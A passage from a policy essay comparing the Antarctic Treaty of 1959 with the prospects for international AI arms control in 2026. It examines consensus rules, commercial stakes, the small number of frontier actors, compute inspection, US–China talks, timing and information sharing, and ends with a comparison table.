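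None of these disputes is about the ban on military bases, and the veto that causes the deadlock also protects that ban. Any amendment to the treaty needs the consent of all 29 voting members, as Musto notes, so a single objection would block an exception for a base. Under consensus, a rule with no end date continues unless everyone agrees to change it, while a rule that needs renewal lapses if anyone objects. Daily Maverick reports that a conservation measure for the krill fishery lapsed after China and Russia blocked its renewal. Several governments linked this to the region's highest krill catch in decades. Anyone designing an agreement between rivals might learn more from this contrast than from how long the treaty has lasted.

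The military ban may face harder tests. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), a commentary from a Polish research centre, finds that Chinese research facilities in the region play an important role in China's rivalry with the United States in space. Scientists and armed forces can both use equipment that receives satellite data, and an inspector may not be able to tell which of them an antenna serves. The commentary also finds that China is interested in krill now and possibly in minerals after 2048, when the parties can more easily reopen the mining ban. But Reuters' *China Adopts Law on Antarctic Activities and Environmental Protection* (2026) reports that China has also adopted a law meant to improve research and tighten control of its Antarctic exploration.

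### The selection problem

The treaty's survival is also the reason people cite it, which distorts the evidence. Suppose rivals sign ten early agreements and three last. A writer looking for encouraging examples will find the three, which still have meetings and anniversaries, more easily than the seven that collapsed. Readers then see three successes out of three, when the actual rate was three in ten. Adding more examples picked the same way would not correct this bias.

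In Scharre and Lamberth's table, how successful arms control looks depends heavily on which cases are chosen. The entries for Antarctica, space, the Moon and the seabed are all successes. Of the twelve entries for the period from 1868 to the Second World War, four failed and two were short-lived. Three of those six, the rules on gas projectiles, air attacks and submarine warfare, broke down in wartime. The Antarctic ban has never been tested by a war between the great powers. The table only partly corrects for forgotten failures, because it omits limits that governments considered but never formally attempted.

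Polar history has the same gap. The only polar demilitarisation treaty, which covers Antarctica, succeeded. The Arctic mattered more to the superpowers' defences and has no such treaty, so a survey that looks only at treaties leaves it out.

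## Where Antarctica in 1959 and AI in 2026 differ

Critics of AI arms control usually dispute the comparison with nuclear treaties, because supporters cite those most. Their objections need some adapting to apply to Antarctica, and they don't raise the most obvious difference, money, against the Antarctic precedent.

### Money

Nobody earned much from Antarctica in 1959, apart from whaling in the surrounding ocean, which the treaty did not regulate, so the twelve governments could sign without asking any large company to give up revenue. Much more money is at stake in AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will make between $4 trillion and $9 trillion of capital investments over five years. He also repeats a calculation that, at the top of that range, the companies would need about $2.7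 trillion of annual revenue to earn a 10 per cent return. Companies with that much to earn back have a strong reason to resist any limit on what they may build or sell.

Supporters of the precedent can answer that Antarctic restraint held when minerals became important. In the early 1980s the treaty parties started negotiating rules for mining, and in 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed it under strict controls, but the convention never took effect. The Strategist's *The Moon’s Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* (2024), an Australian commentary, blames the failure on the United Nations, whose General Assembly had called on the parties in 1986 to suspend the talks until every country could take part.

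But the parties finished the convention two years after that resolution, so UN pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The more direct cause was that Australia and France, both claimants without whom the convention could not take effect, declined to sign it in 1989 and proposed protecting the continent instead. In 1991 the parties signed the Madrid Protocol on environmental protection, whose Article 7 bans all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, though the parties can review it from 2048.

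With the protocol, governments tightened a restraint after a resource had started to look valuable, but this is weaker evidence for AI than it first appears. No company was mining in Antarctica, and nobody had found a deposit that would clearly repay the cost of extracting it, so governments gave up only a hoped-for gain and investors lost almost nothing. The default also favoured restraint, because mining could not begin without an agreement and two governments were enough to prevent one. With AI, where an agreement is needed to stop development, the same two refusals would let it continue.

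### The number of actors

The governments that signed the treaty in 1959 controlled their own expeditions, so if Eisenhower agreed to build no military bases, the US Navy would build none. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that governments also led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development and may give national interests less weight. Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control was easier during the Cold War because the two superpowers could settle most of an agreement between themselves and bring other states along. As a technology spreads, more governments have to join an agreement.

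Frontier AI, however, has few actors. Ferguson estimates that there are about five leading companies, though "perhaps just two" and at most a dozen, and calls the United States and China a duopoly. Taiwan makes nearly all the most sophisticated chips, and China cannot buy the Dutch machines it needs to make them efficiently at home. By Ferguson's count, an AI agreement might need fewer signatures than the Antarctic Treaty, which also had to satisfy seven territorial claimants.

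Governments can also give these companies orders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department demanded that Anthropic treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) uses the episode to argue that such rules work poorly because users can talk nearly any model out of its safeguards. But the episode also shows that a government can bring a private developer under its control within days or weeks if it wants to badly enough.

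The harder problem is that concentration at the frontier doesn't last. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Deakin University researcher Muhammad Amir notes Anthropic's claim that people could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the June order in rival systems. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that other developers, including some that publish their models openly, would match its Mythos model within six to eighteen months. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared after 14 and 15 months.

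An agreement between two governments and a handful of companies could therefore restrain the newest systems for a year or so. After that, it would need more members, or controls on chips tight enough to keep newcomers out. The Antarctic Treaty also gained members, but slowly, and none of them had a military base in Antarctica when they joined.

### Boundaries and inspection

Anyone with a map can tell whether a station lies south of 60° south. AI has no such line. Dodge and Hochberg observe that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. (A footnote says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of their article in which this argument appears.)

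Fujimoto and Benz describe how arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements instead of a map. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement for AI that would reveal a dangerous capability before it does harm. Researchers are trying to read a model's internal workings, but not all experts would yet accept their findings as proof.

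The best reply is that inspectors could check the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and Lamberth and Scharre think governments could restrict that computing power if they can observe or track it. Such a limit could work despite some smuggling, because a forbidden project would need a very large number of chips. An AI agreement could then open every large data centre to foreign inspectors, much as the Antarctic Treaty opens every station.

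Dodge and Hochberg doubt that anyone can track the chips well enough. They cite three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. These cases are good evidence that export controls can be evaded, but weaker evidence that tracking would fail under a treaty, because China never agreed to the controls and has no obligation to help enforce them.

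Lamberth and Scharre raise a more basic difficulty, which is that if only the software separates a permitted system from a banned one, a state can change the software after the inspectors leave. To build a secret base in Antarctica, a government would have to ship in materials, work through short summers and hide the finished buildings from every later visit, so even infrequent inspections have a fair chance of catching it. A military drone could receive forbidden targeting software the day after it passed inspection and look exactly the same.

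Lamberth and Scharre suggest two remedies for the problem of quick software updates. Governments could install devices that continuously monitor military systems and report any change in software, or they could build the limits into the chips. Continuous monitoring would need better technology and far more intrusion than the Antarctic Treaty ever required. It could also cause a crisis, because a routine update on the eve of a conflict might trigger an alert and convince a rival that the other side was cheating. They consider inspections a weak option until someone solves the update problem.

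The objection is strongest for finished weapons and weaker for training large models. A forbidden training run takes weeks, so inspectors at the data centre would have some time to notice it. But once training ends, the developer can copy the model and run it on much less hardware, out of the inspectors' reach.

Parties to an AI agreement would also have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, whereas the Antarctic Treaty's boundary at 60° south has not moved. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If the same rate applied to a banned capability, developers could reach it three years after the agreement with a sixteenth of the original compute. Under the Antarctic system's consensus rule, any one party could block a reduction in the limit.

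Governments might refuse inspections even if the methods worked. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the main obstacle is political, because checks could expose confidential parts of a model or its training to outsiders just as the great powers have begun to guard them closely. An advanced data centre contains far more secret information than the Antarctic stations that the Soviet Union opened to inspection.

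### What the rivals want

The superpowers distrusted each other in 1959, but both wanted military bases kept out of Antarctica. The United States and China also share some interests in AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the subject "AI", while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

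Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would keep competing but would share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two positions.

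The most substantial result concerned weapons. Bessent announced the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week. Udinmwen writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work.

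Amir recommends two measures, human control and a crisis channel, in place of a pause on AI development. Each protects the state that adopts it, whatever its rival does. For example, a state whose machine starts a war by mistake is in danger even if its rival's machines work as intended. The autumn agreements resemble the Antarctic Treaty in that neither side had to give up much that it wanted. But they include no right of inspection, and a rival would find it very hard to tell whether a human was making the decisions. They also put no limit on frontier AI. Amir doubts that Beijing would pause while American companies held the lead, or that Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was complying.

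Dodge and Hochberg are more hostile. They expect China to sign and cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to the agreement, and they think China favours limits because a slowdown helps whoever is behind. Ferguson agrees that China is behind but supports limits, arguing that China should want them now because it also has reason to fear an American attack. Ferguson thinks the United States should want them too, because an insecure China might move against Taiwan and its chip factories.

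Soviet behaviour gives Ferguson's hope only limited support. By Ferguson's own account, the Soviets would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until they had caught up with the United States. They signed the Antarctic Treaty much earlier, while they were still behind, but that treaty did not lock them into second place. A cap on frontier AI at today's levels might do so to China. A cap that let China catch up first would require the United States to give up the lead that Bessent wants to protect. The Antarctic Treaty treated both sides equally and required little sacrifice from either, and nobody has yet found a similar bargain for frontier AI.

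### Timing

The Antarctic Treaty banned military uses that had barely begun, while military AI is already in service. By May 2025, more than 20,000 people in 35 American military organisations were using Maven, Palantir's data and targeting system, according to an admiral Ferguson cites. Maven helped American forces in Iran, where the Pentagon reported striking more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson suspects that press accounts exaggerate how much AI contributed. Even so, it is too late to ban military AI as a whole before armed forces rely on it, which is when Lamberth and Scharre think weapons are often easier to ban.

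Leicht doubts that it was ever a realistic opportunity. Governments keep discovering that AI matters more than they thought, and each discovery changes what they want from an agreement. The European Union's AI Act began as technical regulation of a minor issue and nearly failed once politicians saw the economic stakes. Leicht expects narrow deals prompted by a crisis or ruinous costs. Britain joined such a deal, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, when it could no longer afford the naval arms race.

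The Antarctic Treaty was signed nineteen months after Eisenhower invited other countries to negotiate it, and no disaster had forced them to act. But Antarctica changed little during those months. AI negotiators would be writing rules for systems that developers might replace before the text was ready.

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, has a better claim to be early because no company has announced such a system. Comparison with the earlier treaties suggests that whether the ban would be preemptive depends on what it forbids. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was preemptive because neither superpower had stationed a nuclear warhead in orbit, though both already had warheads and rockets. It let both keep their ground-based missiles.

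A ban on superintelligence would be early in the same sense, but it would interrupt work already under way. Developers would approach superintelligence by training successively more capable models, as they do now. Nobody knows which model would be the first to reach it, so a cautious agreement would have to set its limit lower and prohibit some systems that companies already plan to build.

(The White House's vocabulary makes this more confusing. Since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, a ban on superintelligence in that sense would cover products people use every day.)

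The governments would also be giving up something they may consider decisive, whereas no one at the National Security Council spoke of Antarctica that way. Ferguson quotes Bessent telling an interviewer, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over."

### Openness

The Antarctic Treaty's duty to share research carries little risk, because few discoveries about ice or wildlife would help an enemy. In AI, publishing a method or model may give others the capability that an agreement is meant to contain.

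Dodge and Hochberg cite another Eisenhower initiative as a precedent, the 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed sharing nuclear materials and knowledge for civilian use. Some of the technology and trained people later ended up in national weapons programmes, and Dodge and Hochberg expect an international AI organisation to spread dangerous technology in the same way. Lamberth and Scharre describe how quickly a single release can spread such technology. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but someone leaked it on an internet forum. After such a leak, a limit on training compute can no longer contain the model.

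An AI agreement could involve less sharing than the Antarctic Treaty requires. The exchanges Bessent described concern testing methods and serious incidents. A company can explain how it checks whether a model will help someone make a pathogen without giving away the model. Lamberth and Scharre also hope inspectors may one day be able to verify what a piece of software does without seeing its private details.

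Safety information and dangerous information overlap. Mythos found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system used to protect networks, for 27 years. Telling the maintainers about such a flaw lets them repair it, but publishing it before they do gives attackers a chance to use it. Anthropic gave more than fifty large organisations access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. This is a sensible way to share, but it depends on choosing whom to trust, and two rival governments would choose differently. The Antarctic Treaty avoided the problem because the same openness served both science and verification. An AI agreement would need openness for verification while keeping much of the science closed.

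On several of these conditions, space in 1967 falls between Antarctica in 1959 and AI in 2026:

| Condition | Antarctica, 1959 | Space, 1967 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Little income on land and doubtful military use | Valuable satellites, but little need for nuclear weapons in orbit | Trillions of dollars in expected investment and hopes of military advantage |
| Actors | Twelve governments | Two dominant governments and a few smaller programmes | Two leading governments, about five leading companies and many followers |
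| Boundaries | A fixed line and stations open to inspection | A clear boundary on the Moon, but no right to inspect satellites | Large data centres that inspectors can visit, but software that developers can copy or change |
| Politics | Rivals with a common interest in keeping bases out | Rivals with a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit | Rivals that endorse human control but compete for the lead |
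| Timing | Military use had barely begun | Military satellites in service, but no nuclear weapons stationed in orbit | Wide civilian and military use, but no announced superintelligence |
| Openness | Sharing results carried little risk | Governments shared some results and kept military satellites secret | Sharing results can spread dangerous capabilities |
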